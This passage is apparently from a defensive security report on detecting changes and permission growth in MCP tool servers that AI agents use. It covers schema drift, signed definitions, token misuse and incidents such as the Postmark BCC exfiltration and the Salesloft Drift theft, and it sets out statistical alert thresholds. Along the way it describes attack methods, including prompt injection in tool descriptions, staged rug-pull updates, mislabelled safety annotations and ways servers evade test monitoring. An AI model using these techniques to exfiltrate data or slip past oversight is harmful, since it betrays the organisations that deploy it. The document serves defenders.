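Backward compatibility, which software developers usually check when something changes, is a poor guide to risk. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server with a tool that executes commands. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 also accepted `shell`, which could be any text. Every old call remained valid, but the agent could now choose a different shell, so a company that had restricted the commands with one shell in mind could no longer tell what might run.

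| Change | Do old calls still work? | Possible consequence | Example in the payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded description | Yes | None, or a new instruction to the agent | "Amount in euros" becomes "amount in cents" |
| New optional field | Usually | The agent sets something the server used to decide | `payee_iban` |
| New required field | No | Calls fail, and the agent has to supply a value nobody has reviewed | `cost_centre` |
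| Changed type | Often not | Calls fail, or checks on the value stop working | `amount` changes from a number to text |
| Widened allowed values | Yes | The agent can choose an option nobody approved | `currency` accepts any code |
| Altered safety annotation | Yes | A confirmation rule no longer applies | The tool now claims only to read data |

The effects of rewording a description can range from nothing to a serious loss. If the description changes to "amount in cents" while the server still expects euros, the agent will turn an invoice for €4,250 into a draft for €425,000, and comparing types would not reveal the change.

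Well-meant changes can also cause failures. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 201 tasks, first with the original MCP servers and then with versions that a language model had altered to imitate common updates. When a train-ticket tool gained optional fields for minimum and maximum price, GPT-5.4 set both to zero and found no trains. After a new description of a tool for fetching web pages mentioned a "configurable request body", Claude Sonnet 4.6 added invalid options to a search URL, failed to get the page, and published an outdated list of papers. Overall, task scores fell by 13.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may perform better. Removing redundant tools or parameters had a negligible effect, so a company can give such removals a lower priority if its agent doesn't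 use the removed items.

Automatic sorting can also miss new optional fields. Ameur and colleagues built a rule that requires fresh approval only if a change lets the agent send a value that the old schema would have rejected. By their definitions, adding `payee_iban` would not require approval. The payment tool's schema never forbade undeclared fields, so formally it already accepted a field of that name with any content. Declaring the field as text narrows what the schema allows. In practice, though, a model is unlikely to send a field that no definition mentions. The company should therefore treat every newly named field as new, even if the old schema would have accepted it. It should also prefer servers whose schemas set `additionalProperties` to `false`, which makes them reject undeclared fields.

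Field names don't reliably show which changes are dangerous. In a staged test by Ameur and colleagues, a deployment tool's `env` field, which had accepted only `test`, was changed to accept more values. A program that looked for risky-sounding names missed the change because `env` matched none of its patterns. Two of the researchers also labelled real arguments by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. By these labels, about a quarter of the arguments the program had flagged were harmless, and it had missed at least 40 per cent of the risky ones, including `saveScript`.

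Alerts on safety annotations should cover changes in both directions. The rule by Ameur and colleagues requires approval again only when a tool's declared risk rises, for example when it no longer claims to be read-only. But a malicious server has more reason to lower the declared risk. If a company's gateway skips confirmation for read-only tools, a server could mark a tool that releases payments as read-only and avoid the check. Most software currently ignores these annotations, so a change matters most where the company's own rules depend on them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 applications and development kits that host agents, and in 39 of them a hint that a tool was destructive had no effect.

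An attacker can also split a change into steps that each look harmless. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists this gradual drift as an example of a rug pull. In another staged test by Ameur and colleagues, one update opened a schema to undeclared fields and a later one declared the field the attacker wanted. Monitoring should therefore compare each new version with both the previous release and the last version that someone reviewed in full.

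### How often definitions change

Liu and colleagues collected 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the tools in the first version and removed another 22.1 per cent. The most common changes in the published packages were edits to descriptions and additions of new tools. These results show that a company can't expect definitions to stay as approved, though they don't give a monthly rate of change because the comparison covers each server's whole history.

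Ameur and colleagues measured how many alerts this would cause. They installed 604 releases of 39 server packages published between January 2025 and September 2026, retrieved the tool list from each, and compared successive releases. A company that flagged every change to an existing tool would have received 2,004 alerts. The input schema had changed in 1,197 cases, and only the description or title had changed in the other 807. By their count, at least 76 of the changes, just under 4 per cent, let the agent control something important, such as the destination of data or the target of an action. The percentage may not hold elsewhere, because the sample consisted of official servers and popular packages that run locally, and a few servers account for many of the changes.

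All 2,004 changes arrived in published releases. The third-party packages produced 1,895 alerts in 228 updates, or about eight per update. If the company reviewed each update as a whole, it would have at most 228 reviews, 88 per cent fewer than if it reviewed each alert separately.

If the company installs a server itself, staff can do this review before an update goes live. They pin the installed version to prevent automatic updates, install the new release on a test machine, and fetch its tool list there. Someone then reads the combined diff alongside the release notes and stores the new hashes. When the release goes into production, its definitions match the stored hashes, so no alert appears. If a definition changes when nobody has deployed anything, the alert deserves prompt attention.

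The supplier of a remote server can update it at any time. The current protocol recommends that servers identify themselves in each result, so the company can record the reported version and check it against the supplier's change log. If a definition changes but the version number doesn't, that is a warning sign. A matching log entry explains when the definition changed, but it doesn't show that the change is safe, since an attacker can also publish a release.

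Ignoring classes of change that seem harmless also reduces alerts. The rule by Ameur and colleagues would have required approval 645 times, about a third of the full number. But it ignores descriptions, and the WhatsApp attack was entirely in a description. Adding back the 807 changes that affected only a description or title brings the total to about 1,450. The saving is then 28 per cent at most, because schema changes that the rule lets through may also have come with new descriptions. Reviewing each release as a whole saves more work and covers every class of change.

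### Whether clients ask again

In September 2026 Ameur and colleagues examined eight products to see what happens when an approved tool's schema widens. They built a server whose `read_file` tool changed partway through a session. The tool lost its sandbox restriction and gained a field for a web address where data could be sent, while its name and description stayed the same. The server also sent the official change notice. The researchers ran four of the products against this server, read the source code of VS Code and relied on documentation for the other three.

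None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked for approval again after a tool changed. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor didn't show whether they do. VS Code derives a tool's identifier from its name, so an earlier approval survives the change. Vercel's AI SDK can report that a tool has changed, but only if the developer turns the option on. Unlike a program that hashes names and types, the scanner mcp-scan hashed only the description, so it gave no warning when the schema changed. Its developers removed that check in version 0.4.6.

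According to *When Neither Side Confirms*, 32 of the 41 hosts have no approval step before an ordinary MCP call in their default setup, and 7 prompt the user. These figures don't directly measure what happens after a tool definition changes, but a user who never sees a prompt has little chance of noticing an altered tool. A company that wants to know about changes therefore has to compare the definitions itself.

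### Changes behind an unchanged definition

A matching hash shows only that the definition hasn't changed since somebody approved it. If the description contained a hostile instruction when it was approved, the hash will still match. Reviewers therefore have to read the full text before approving it, including any part that the host's interface doesn't display. The hash also doesn't cover the data a tool returns. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs made an agent leak WhatsApp contacts without a malicious server, by sending the user a message that contained instructions.

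The server's code can also change while the definition stays the same, as in the attack on users of `postmark-mcp`, an unofficial Postmark server. Koi, the security company that reported the attack, writes that the developer copied code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages. Fifteen versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the attacker's address in the blind-copy field of every email. Koi writes of that release, "Nothing else changes," which would mean that the tool's name, description and schema stayed the same and that comparing definition hashes would not have detected the change. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm.

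The number of organisations affected is uncertain, and neither Koi nor ThaiCERT counted them. Koi guessed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gives about 300 organisations. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious release to 17 September 2025 and reports just over 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared.

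A hash of the package's files would have changed with version 1.0.16, but it changes with every release, so it can only signal when staff should look at the code. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have found one new line containing an outside email address. *MCP-38* lists less visible variants, such as a malicious update to a library that the server depends on, or a server that redirects its traffic to another machine. The company can't inspect a remote server's code at all. In the staged tests by Ameur and colleagues, an attack that changed only the server's behaviour succeeded against every rule they tried, including an exact match of the whole definition.

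Checking the tool's output can reveal some of these changes. If a definition includes an output schema, the Model Context Protocol requires the server to return structured results that conform to it and recommends that clients check them. These checks catch missing fields and wrong types. The company can add its own checks, such as comparing the amount in the draft the accounting server reports with the amount in the request. Such checks would not have exposed the Postmark copy, because the server could send the extra email and still return its usual success message.

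The test calls that check for missing log records can also reveal side effects like this one, if the company repeats them regularly and checks what happened in the outside service. For the mail server, the company could send a message to one of its own mailboxes and then look up the recipients in the email service's delivery log, because the received message doesn't show blind-copy recipients. For the accounting server, it could create a draft for a dummy supplier and check every field. The test should compare details that should stay the same, such as the number of recipients, and ignore timestamps and identifiers.

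A daily test would find a permanent change within a day, but it can miss a change that affects only some calls. If the server copies one email in a hundred at random, 30 daily tests have only a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of including a copied message. A server might also recognise the test mailbox and behave normally for it, so test calls should resemble ordinary ones. The record-by-record comparison of real calls with the outside service's log can still catch a server that behaves normally only during tests.

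### Signed definitions

A stored hash is no help when a tool first appears, because the company has nothing to compare it with. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that the provider sign each definition. The provider creates the signature with a private key, and the client checks it with the matching public key. If the check fails, the client rejects the tool. If it succeeds, the client looks up the version that the user approved earlier:

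| Definition received | Client's response |
|---|---|
| No earlier approval | Ask the user to approve the tool |
| Same version number, same content | Continue |
| Same version number, different content | Report possible tampering and ask again |
| Higher version number | Ask the user to approve the new version |
| Lower version number | Follow the company's policy, such as a warning or a block |

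The client then stores the new hash, version and permissions. The signature lets the client tell who published a definition, which a hash alone can't do. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could not have signed his definition with Postmark's key, so users who insisted on Postmark's signature would have been protected. But he could have signed with his own key, and users who had come to trust that key over fifteen versions would have had no reason to doubt the next version.

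Bhatt and colleagues also try to cover changes in the server's code. A tool definition can include a hash of the API contract, a formal description of the requests accepted by the API behind the tool. A change to that contract would force a new version and a new approval. But a server can add a blind-copy recipient without changing the contract. And because the provider computes the hash, a dishonest provider could leave the old value in place when the contract does change.

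Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme has drawbacks, including the need to manage keys securely, extra delay, and the need for both tool providers and client developers to adopt it. The standard fields of an MCP definition still don't include a signature. Users would also have to approve every new version. Ameur and colleagues counted 2,004 changes, which suggests that users could face many requests and may approve them without reading.

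*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a system that, according to the paper, already runs in production. It admits a server based on a signed statement and an approved list of its tools. The system does not yet support expiry or revocation of individual statements, so a server might keep its clearance after an attacker takes it over. Ameur and colleagues point out that the list contains only tool names, so a tool with a changed schema would pass if it kept its old name. A company that uses signatures therefore still has to compare each tool definition with the version it approved.

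## Detecting growth in what a connector can reach or do

An agent can gain power even if the hash of every approved tool definition stays the same. Connector escalation takes four forms: an administrator widens the scope of the agent's token, the server adds a new tool, the agent starts using access it had from the start but hadn't used, or the agent starts working under an identity with more permissions. A check for one form can miss the others.

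| Form | Telemetry | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The token gains scopes | The token's scopes, as the service that issued it lists them; the log of scope requests | Present scopes minus approved scopes |
| The server adds tools | `tools/list` responses, fetched with the agent's credential | Present tools minus approved tools |
| The agent uses a permission for the first time | Call records and the outside service's access log | Permissions used today minus those used in the past 90 days |
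| The agent switches to a stronger identity or connector | Agent, connector and credential in each call record | Credentials the agent used today minus those approved for it |

The list of scopes should come from the authorization server, the service that issues tokens, because the client's configuration shows only what the client asked for. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* notes that the server may grant less. In the test for added tools, a renamed tool appears as one removal and one addition. A single new scope can add several tools, so the company should group related changes into one alert.

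The switch to a stronger identity is the easiest form of growth to overlook. Suppose a developer fixing a fault copies the token the finance manager uses to release payments into the invoice agent's configuration, then forgets to remove it. The agent can now release payments, but comparing each connector with its own past won't reveal this, because neither the tokens nor the server has changed. The company can detect it only by checking which credentials each agent uses, which works best if every agent has its own.

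### Present permissions minus approved permissions

One exact comparison covers new scopes, new tools and new identities. The company lists everything the agent could do today and subtracts everything that someone approved. Each entry in the lists has four parts: a scope, a tool that relies on it, a resource the tool can reach, and whether the tool reads or writes there. If *P* is the set of present entries across all the agent's credentials and connectors, and *A* is the approved set, the growth is

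*G* = *P* \ *A*

where the backslash means the entries of *P* that are not in *A*.

In March the company approved the invoice agent's mail connector for reading only. The scope `mail:read` covers the 14 mailboxes of the finance department, and the server offers one tool to search messages and another to open them. That makes 28 approved entries (2 tools × 14 mailboxes). On Monday 21 September the comparison produces this result:

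```diff
 invoice-agent / mail-production
 approved 2026-03-09     current 2026-09-21

   mail:read   search_messages   14 finance mailboxes   read
   mail:read   read_message      14 finance mailboxes   read
+  mail:send   send_message      14 finance mailboxes   write
```

The connector now has 42 entries, and the 14 new ones let the agent send mail from any mailbox in the department.

If the administrator had added the scope on Monday but the server had not offered `send_message` until Friday, no complete new entry would have existed until Friday. The company should therefore also compare scopes and tools separately, which would have revealed the new scope on Monday.

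Comparing scope names can show growth where there is none, because a broad scope may imply narrower ones. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires servers to account for such hierarchies. If `mail:full` implies both reading and sending, a token that holds it gains nothing when someone adds `mail:send`. The company should expand each scope into the actions it permits and compare the actions.

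A supplier can also change what a scope permits without changing its name, which the Model Context Protocol security guidance lists as a common mistake. A daily test call can reveal this change. A script uses a token with only the `mail:read` scope to try to send a message to one of the company's own mailboxes. The call should be refused. If the message arrives, the scope permits more than the reviewers thought.

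Some connectors don't provide enough information to fill in all four parts. The NSA notes that MCP implementations with authentication often don't distinguish between permissions to create, read, update and delete. Servers on the user's machine take their credentials from their environment and don't follow MCP's authorization rules. In both cases the company has to look up the permissions in the outside service.

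### Paths across several connectors

The agent can already read purchase orders, with their prices and suppliers, through the accounting connector. Until now, neither connector gave it a way to send that information outside the company. With the mail connector's new sending permission, it could use `send_message` to email a purchase order to anyone. The permission looks like a modest change to a reviewer who considers only the mail connector, and two reviewers who each looked at one connector might reasonably approve both without noticing what the agent could do with them together.

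A single connector can also provide the whole path from private data to public disclosure. The NSA describes this problem in the GitHub MCP server. Users grant the server's tools blanket access to act on their behalf, so the tools may be able to read and write in both private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could read sensitive content in a private repository and publish it in a public one without the user's knowledge. Comparing current permissions with approved ones would not detect this problem, because the user granted all of this access at the start. Separate credentials for reading private repositories and writing to public ones would allow the user to withhold one.

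The instruction to use such a path can come from a different connector, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, or from any outside text the agent reads.

The company can find these paths by labeling each connector's permissions as a private source, an outlet to the outside, or both, and then pairing every source with every outlet the same agent can use. Before the change, the invoice agent's own connectors gave it two private sources (mail and purchase orders) and no outlet, so it had no paths. After the change, it has two. For an agent with ten private sources, one new outlet would create ten paths.

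A tool correctly annotated as read-only can still be an outlet. A web search tool, for example, sends its search terms to another company. The agent that checks suppliers already has a search tool, and the invoice agent can reach that tool by delegating to it.

The number of paths doesn't show whether any data has travelled along them, and many useful agents need at least one. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions by email has to read private records and send messages. The company can approve that path and raise an alert only when a new one appears. The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that tools for public data stay apart from those for financial or health records. It also recommends an outgoing proxy that permits connections only to specific addresses. The proxy would block some paths even if the comparison missed them, but a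 permitted mail service can still deliver a message to anyone.

### The share of granted permission that an agent uses

A comparison of permissions finds nothing when an agent starts using access it already had. The company therefore needs a record of what the agent normally uses. The used share summarises it:

used share = entries used during the period ÷ entries granted

In the 90 days before the mail connector changed, the invoice agent had searched and opened messages only in the invoices mailbox. It had used 2 of its 28 entries, or 7 per cent.

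A low share matters because anyone who misleads the agent or steals its token can use the permissions the agent doesn't need. WorkOS, which sells identity software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The call goes ahead because the user granted the necessary scope when connecting the server three hours earlier, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard way for the server to check whether a person is still present. The MCP guidance says a broad token is also hard to revoke, because revoking it stops every workflow that relies on it. It also warns that companies start to treat excessive requests as normal if they don't measure them.

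The used share is a poor way to detect new activity, however, because it can stay the same when the agent starts using a new power. Suppose the connector gains the 14 sending entries and the agent then sends its first message from the invoices mailbox. It has now used 3 of 42 entries, which is again 7 per cent. To detect this, the company has to keep the list of used entries and flag any that appear for the first time.

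The share of permissions used is more useful for deciding which connectors to trim, but it counts every permission equally. An agent that uses nine of its ten permissions has a high share even if the unused one lets it release payments. Some permissions are needed only at the end of the year, so the company should ask the agent's owner before removing any that look unused.

Both measures depend on knowing which resource a call reached. If the agent runs a search without naming a mailbox, the search may cover all 14, and the arguments in the call record won't show which ones it reached. The company has to get that list from the mail service's own log.

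### How an agent obtains more scopes

Where servers communicate over HTTP and use the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client's requests for scopes can be traced. A client that calls without a valid token receives a 401 response, which should name the scopes the client needs. If the response names none, the client requests every scope that the server lists as supported. Under the MCP specification, that list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic functions, but the security guidance describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. Some connectors will therefore have broad access from the start and show no growth later.

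Suppose the mail token still has only `mail:read` when the invoice agent tries to send a message. The server should refuse the call and name the missing scope:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="mail:send"
```

The client can then request a new token, which MCP calls step-up authorization. It asks for the scopes it requested before plus those in the refusal, here `mail:read` and `mail:send`, and repeats the call if it gets them. The specification recommends this for clients that act on behalf of a user, while clients that act on their own behalf may try it or abandon the call. A company whose agent runs unattended can therefore configure it to abandon the call and leave the request to a person.

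Scopes tend to accumulate under this procedure, because each request includes the earlier scopes and no step removes a scope once the task that needed it ends. The server may also ask for more than the call requires. The specification describes the scopes in the refusal as the minimum for the operation, but the security guidance recommends adding related scopes that commonly work together, to save the user repeated requests. A user who wants the agent to send one message may therefore approve several new permissions.

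The security guidance recommends that servers log the scopes requested and granted each time, with an identifier that links the entries. The company should also record which call led to the request and who approved it. Authorization may involve several systems and organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*), so the company may have to combine the client's record of the refused call with the authorization server's record of the grant.

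When a server refuses a call with a 401 response, often the token has only expired. A 403 response with `insufficient_scope` means that the agent tried something its token didn't permit, perhaps by calling a tool the server had just added. Under the specification, clients should retry no more than a few times, so a long run of refusals for the same tool suggests a faulty client or someone testing what the token can do. If a refusal leads to a new scope and then to a successful call in the same trace, with no approval on record, the company should investigate immediately. The specification requires the 401 response for invalid or expired tokens but only recommends the `insufficient_scope` details, so some 403 responses in the log may not name the missing scope.

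### Reused and stolen tokens

An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. To limit misuse, MCP ties each token to one server. The client must name the server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls an outside service to use a separate token for that service and forbids it from passing on the client's.

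The same token should therefore never appear at two servers. If the mail server's log shows that it accepted a call with the accounting token, the server doesn't check tokens properly. If it refused the call, the rule worked, but someone or something tried the wrong token. Servers that pass tokens on also make the evidence less reliable, because the outside service's log may then attribute their requests to somebody else.

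These rules don't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the server it was issued for, where the requests look legitimate. A short-lived token gives the thief less time, but the July 2026 specification only recommends short lifetimes. It does require authorization servers to rotate the refresh tokens that public clients use to get new access tokens. Public clients are those that can't keep a secret, such as desktop applications. To recognise a stolen token, the company has to look at the details of each request, such as the network address, the calling software and the data requested.

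### The theft of the Salesloft Drift tokens

Many companies had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft to take data from Salesforce customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of its investigation, dates these attacks from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each customer's system. They then retrieved details of users and the contents of support cases, and searched what they had taken for passwords, Amazon access keys and Snowflake tokens. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

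The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that was itself a victim, put the number in the hundreds. Its account also gives the times of the attackers' actions in its own Salesforce system:

| Time (UTC) | Action |
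|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14:08 | Log in with the stolen credential |
| 12 August, 22:14:09 | List every type of object in the system |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Look up the structure of support cases and run a broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Count accounts, contacts and users; look up the system's usage limits |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Count the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Export the text of the support cases, from a new network address |
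| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Delete the export job |

The export took less than three and a half minutes. Deleting the job concealed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues also found that the deletions had not affected the logs. They advise customers to check three kinds of Salesforce record: the event logs for the Drift connection's user, the Drift application's logins, and the `UniqueQuery` events, which record the queries that ran. Cloudflare began responding only on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

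The attackers used permissions that the integration already had, so a comparison with the approved permissions would probably have found nothing. An alert on the first use of an operation might have caught them on 12 August, about four and a half days before the export, if the Drift integration had never before listed every type of object. This is conjecture, because Cloudflare doesn't describe what the integration normally requested. The attackers also called Salesforce directly, so a log of the chat agent's own activity would not have contained their queries. Cloudflare acknowledges that traffic between two outside suppliers can be difficult to log, but considers these records essential for a security team.

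Permission to read can also expose credentials for identities with more access. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It found no sign that the attackers had used them, but replaced them all.

In a similar attack in November 2025, attackers used applications from Gainsight, another supplier with connections to Salesforce, to maintain access to several customers' systems, according to Microsoft (2026). In another attack, in 2026, an attacker moved from a connected AI tool made by Context.ai to an employee's account at Vercel, a cloud-hosting company. Trend Micro traces that intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February. In a customer bulletin quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Context.ai said the attacker appeared to have used a compromised token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

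According to Vercel's statement, reproduced in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*, the attacker then took over an employee's Workspace account and used it to reach some of Vercel's environments, including settings that Vercel had not marked as sensitive. Comparing only the AI tool's permissions could not have shown this, because the later steps used the employee's identity. Vercel published the identifier of one connected application so other companies could look for it. A company that already keeps a list of the applications its staff have connected could check for it in minutes.

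### Separating approved growth from the rest

Much of the growth that these tests find will be legitimate, since an agent with new work often needs new access. Suppose the finance department wants the invoice agent to acknowledge each invoice by email. An administrator opens a change ticket, which records the requested change and its approval:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent and credential | `invoice-agent`, `token-0088` |
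| Permission | `mail:send`, `send_message`, invoices mailbox, write |
| New path | Mail and purchase orders to outside recipients |
| Valid | 21 September to 31 December 2026 |
| Requested by / approved by | Accounts supervisor / head of security |

The unexplained growth is *G* \ *T*, where *T* is the set of entries that valid tickets cover. The comparison on 21 September found 14 new entries, and the ticket covers one. The other 13 let the agent send mail from mailboxes that nobody mentioned. Perhaps the mail system offers no narrower scope, or the administrator chose the wrong setting. A program that checked only whether a ticket existed would have closed the alert and left the 13 in place.

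The ticket should name every agent that uses the credential. A ticket for a colleague's project doesn't explain the invoice agent's new access, even if both use the same token. Different people should approve the ticket and make the change, and no agent should be able to open or approve tickets for its own permissions. In an emergency, the administrator may have to make the change first, in which case the company can allow one working day for the ticket and keep the alert open until it arrives.

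Some growth doesn't produce a change ticket. The NSA recommends scanning the company's network for MCP servers that run outside approved change control, and comparing successive scans because servers may change ports. An agent's first use of an old permission doesn't normally produce a ticket either, because nobody has changed the permission. To explain the first use, the company can look for a new release of the agent or a new task in the trace.

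When a ticket expires, its entries leave the approved set. If the token can still send mail on 1 January, the same subtraction will show this. Removing the scope may not take effect immediately, though. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical support system that relies on cached authorization decisions, so an attacker who compromises one component can use account functions that should require a fresh check each time. The company should therefore also search the call records for messages the agent sent after its permission to send ended.

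## Building a baseline and setting an alert threshold

If the invoice agent has permission to open supplier records, it breaks no rule by opening nine in an hour. Whether nine is unusual depends on how many it normally opens. The company therefore needs a baseline of past behaviour and a threshold for how large a departure from it raises an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends detecting anomalies with rules or behavioural baselines, but it doesn't explain how to build a baseline.

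### What to measure

The basic measures are older than AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) quotes James P. Anderson's 1980 list of ways to find intruders who use somebody else's account. Anderson suggested looking for use outside normal hours, and for an abnormal frequency of use, volume of data, or pattern of access to programs and data. An agent's call record already holds the equivalents: the time of each call, the number of calls, the size of the results, and the tools used.

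Normal values differ between agents, even when the agents do similar work. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues released about 4,300 sessions, containing 430,000 tool calls, from their own use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Their project's site, SyFI TraceLab, reports the two agents separately, with 159,000 shell commands, 64,000 file reads and 37,000 file edits for Claude Code. A few tools account for most calls, so a company will have plenty of data on an agent's main tools and very little on the others.

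The company can divide the record in five ways:

| Separate baseline for each | Difference it accounts for in the invoice agent's work |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent that checks suppliers searches the web all day, and the invoice agent never does |
| Task type | A credit note needs more look-ups than an ordinary invoice |
| User role | A finance manager's requests cover more suppliers than a clerk's |
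| Tool | The agent reads purchase orders constantly and rarely opens a supplier's full record |
| Hour | Most invoices arrive during office hours |

Dividing the calls by all five at once leaves too little data in each group. The invoice agent makes 2,400 calls a day, or 67,200 in four weeks. If the company separated them by ten tools, five task types, four user roles and the 168 hours of the week, it would have 33,600 groups averaging two calls each. Starting with the agent and the tool is better, with another division added only if the groups clearly behave differently.

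### How much history a baseline needs

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. It doesn't give a reason for that period, but a calculation shows how precisely that much data can estimate an agent's average activity. Suppose the agent opens supplier records twice an hour on average, and the hourly counts have a variance (a measure of their spread around the average) of 6. After *n* hours, the standard error, or typical error of the estimated average, is √(6/*n*), which is only 0.13 after two weeks (336 hours).

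The same data give a much less precise average for any particular hour. Four weeks contain only four Mondays at 11:00, so the standard error for that hour is 1.2, and a true average of 2 could easily be measured as 1 or 3. Grouping the hours into office hours and all other hours avoids most of this error. Two weeks of data may also miss the end of the month, when an accounts department behaves differently.

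Measuring rare extremes takes far more history than measuring averages. The company would have to wait more than five months to observe the agent's busiest hour out of 4,000. Until then, it has to estimate the extremes with a statistical model.

### Agents without a history

A new agent has no past behaviour, although the exact comparisons of definitions and permissions work from its first day. For the statistical checks, the company can begin with the average of similar agents and give the new agent's own record more weight as it grows:

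estimated rate = (*w* × *m* + *n* × *x*) ÷ (*w* + *n*)

Here *m* is the hourly average of the similar agents, *x* is the new agent's hourly average, and *n* is the number of hours the company has observed it. The weight *w* is the number of hours of observation that *m* counts as. Suppose similar agents open two supplier records an hour and the company sets *w* to 40. If the new agent opens five an hour for its first 20 hours, the estimate is 3. After 200 hours at the same rate, it is 4.5. A larger *w* makes sense when the similar agents behave more alike.

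The estimate moves towards the new agent's behaviour even if that behaviour is faulty or malicious. Someone should therefore read a sample of the early calls before the company accepts them as normal.

A baseline built from one agent can be a poor fit for another with the same purpose if their tools differ. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained a detector on computer-generated agent sessions, using the number of calls to each tool and ten general measures such as session length. When it recognised every tool in the test sessions, it wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the harmless ones. When the researchers hid all the tool names, the figure rose to 66 per cent. No training session had contained an unfamiliar tool, and the detector's formula happened to score sessions without any familiar tool as more likely to be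 attacks. The false-alarm rate of another detector, trained with some tool names hidden, stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. A company that buys a detector with ready-made thresholds should therefore measure the detector's false-alarm rate on the company's own tools before relying on it.

### From an average to a threshold

Suppose the agent that normally opens two supplier records an hour opens nine. The simplest way to judge this is the Poisson model, which describes events that occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the average is *λ*, the chance of exactly *k* calls in an hour is

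P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* ÷ *k*!

With *λ* = 2, the chance of eight or fewer calls is 0.99976, so the chance of nine or more is about 0.00024, or once in 4,200 hours.

A cut-off of nine rarely causes a false alarm for this one pair of agent and tool, but false alarms become common when a company checks many pairs. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. A company with 50 agents and ten tools each has 500 pairs, and checking every pair each hour means 12,000 checks a day. If all the pairs behave like this one, the company should expect about 3 false alarms a day (12,000 × 0.00024).

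The Poisson model also assumes that one call doesn't make another more likely, which is often wrong for agents. For example, an agent handling an invoice with a misspelt supplier name might open six records in a minute to find the right one. Zhu and colleagues found long autonomous loops in their coding sessions, which averaged about 100 tool calls.

The negative binomial model allows for such bursts by letting the underlying rate vary from hour to hour. Its variance is *μ* + *μ*²/*r*, where *μ* is the average and a smaller *r* means stronger bursts. In the Poisson model, by contrast, the variance always equals the average. With an average of 2 and a variance of 6, *r* is 1 and the formula becomes simple:

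P(*k*) = ⅓ × (⅔)^*k*

The chance of nine or more calls is now (⅔)⁹, or about 0.026, and the company should expect about 310 false alarms a day.

| Alert at this many calls an hour | False alarms a day, Poisson | False alarms a day, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 310 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 140 |
| 21 | Practically none | 2.4 |
| 28 | Practically none | 0.14 |

The average is the same in both columns, so a company also has to measure the variance before it can choose a threshold. It can also quickly check the share of hours with no calls, which should be about 14 per cent under this Poisson model and 33 per cent under the negative binomial.

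The cut-off is often easier to choose by working backwards from the number of false alarms staff can review. If they can accept one a week from these counts, the 84,000 weekly checks allow a false-alarm rate of about 0.000012 per check. The cut-off is then 11 calls under the Poisson model and 28 under the negative binomial.

A higher cut-off also lets more misuse through. With a cut-off of 21, an intruder who adds 15 calls to one ordinary hour has about a 91 per cent chance of not triggering an alert. Checking daily totals as well limits how long this can continue, because 15 extra calls every hour would add 360 a day, and the agent normally opens about 48 records a day.

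Some of the variance may follow a predictable pattern. Suppose the agent opens an average of five records an hour during eight office hours, and one every two hours for the rest of the day. The hourly average is still 2, but the variance is 6.5, even if the calls within each period follow the Poisson model exactly. With a separate baseline for each period, nine calls at 11:00 would be unremarkable, since the agent would make nine or more in about one office hour out of 15. Nine calls at 03:00 would almost never happen by chance. The company should account for such patterns first and then measure how bursty the remaining variation is.

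### Why most alerts may be false

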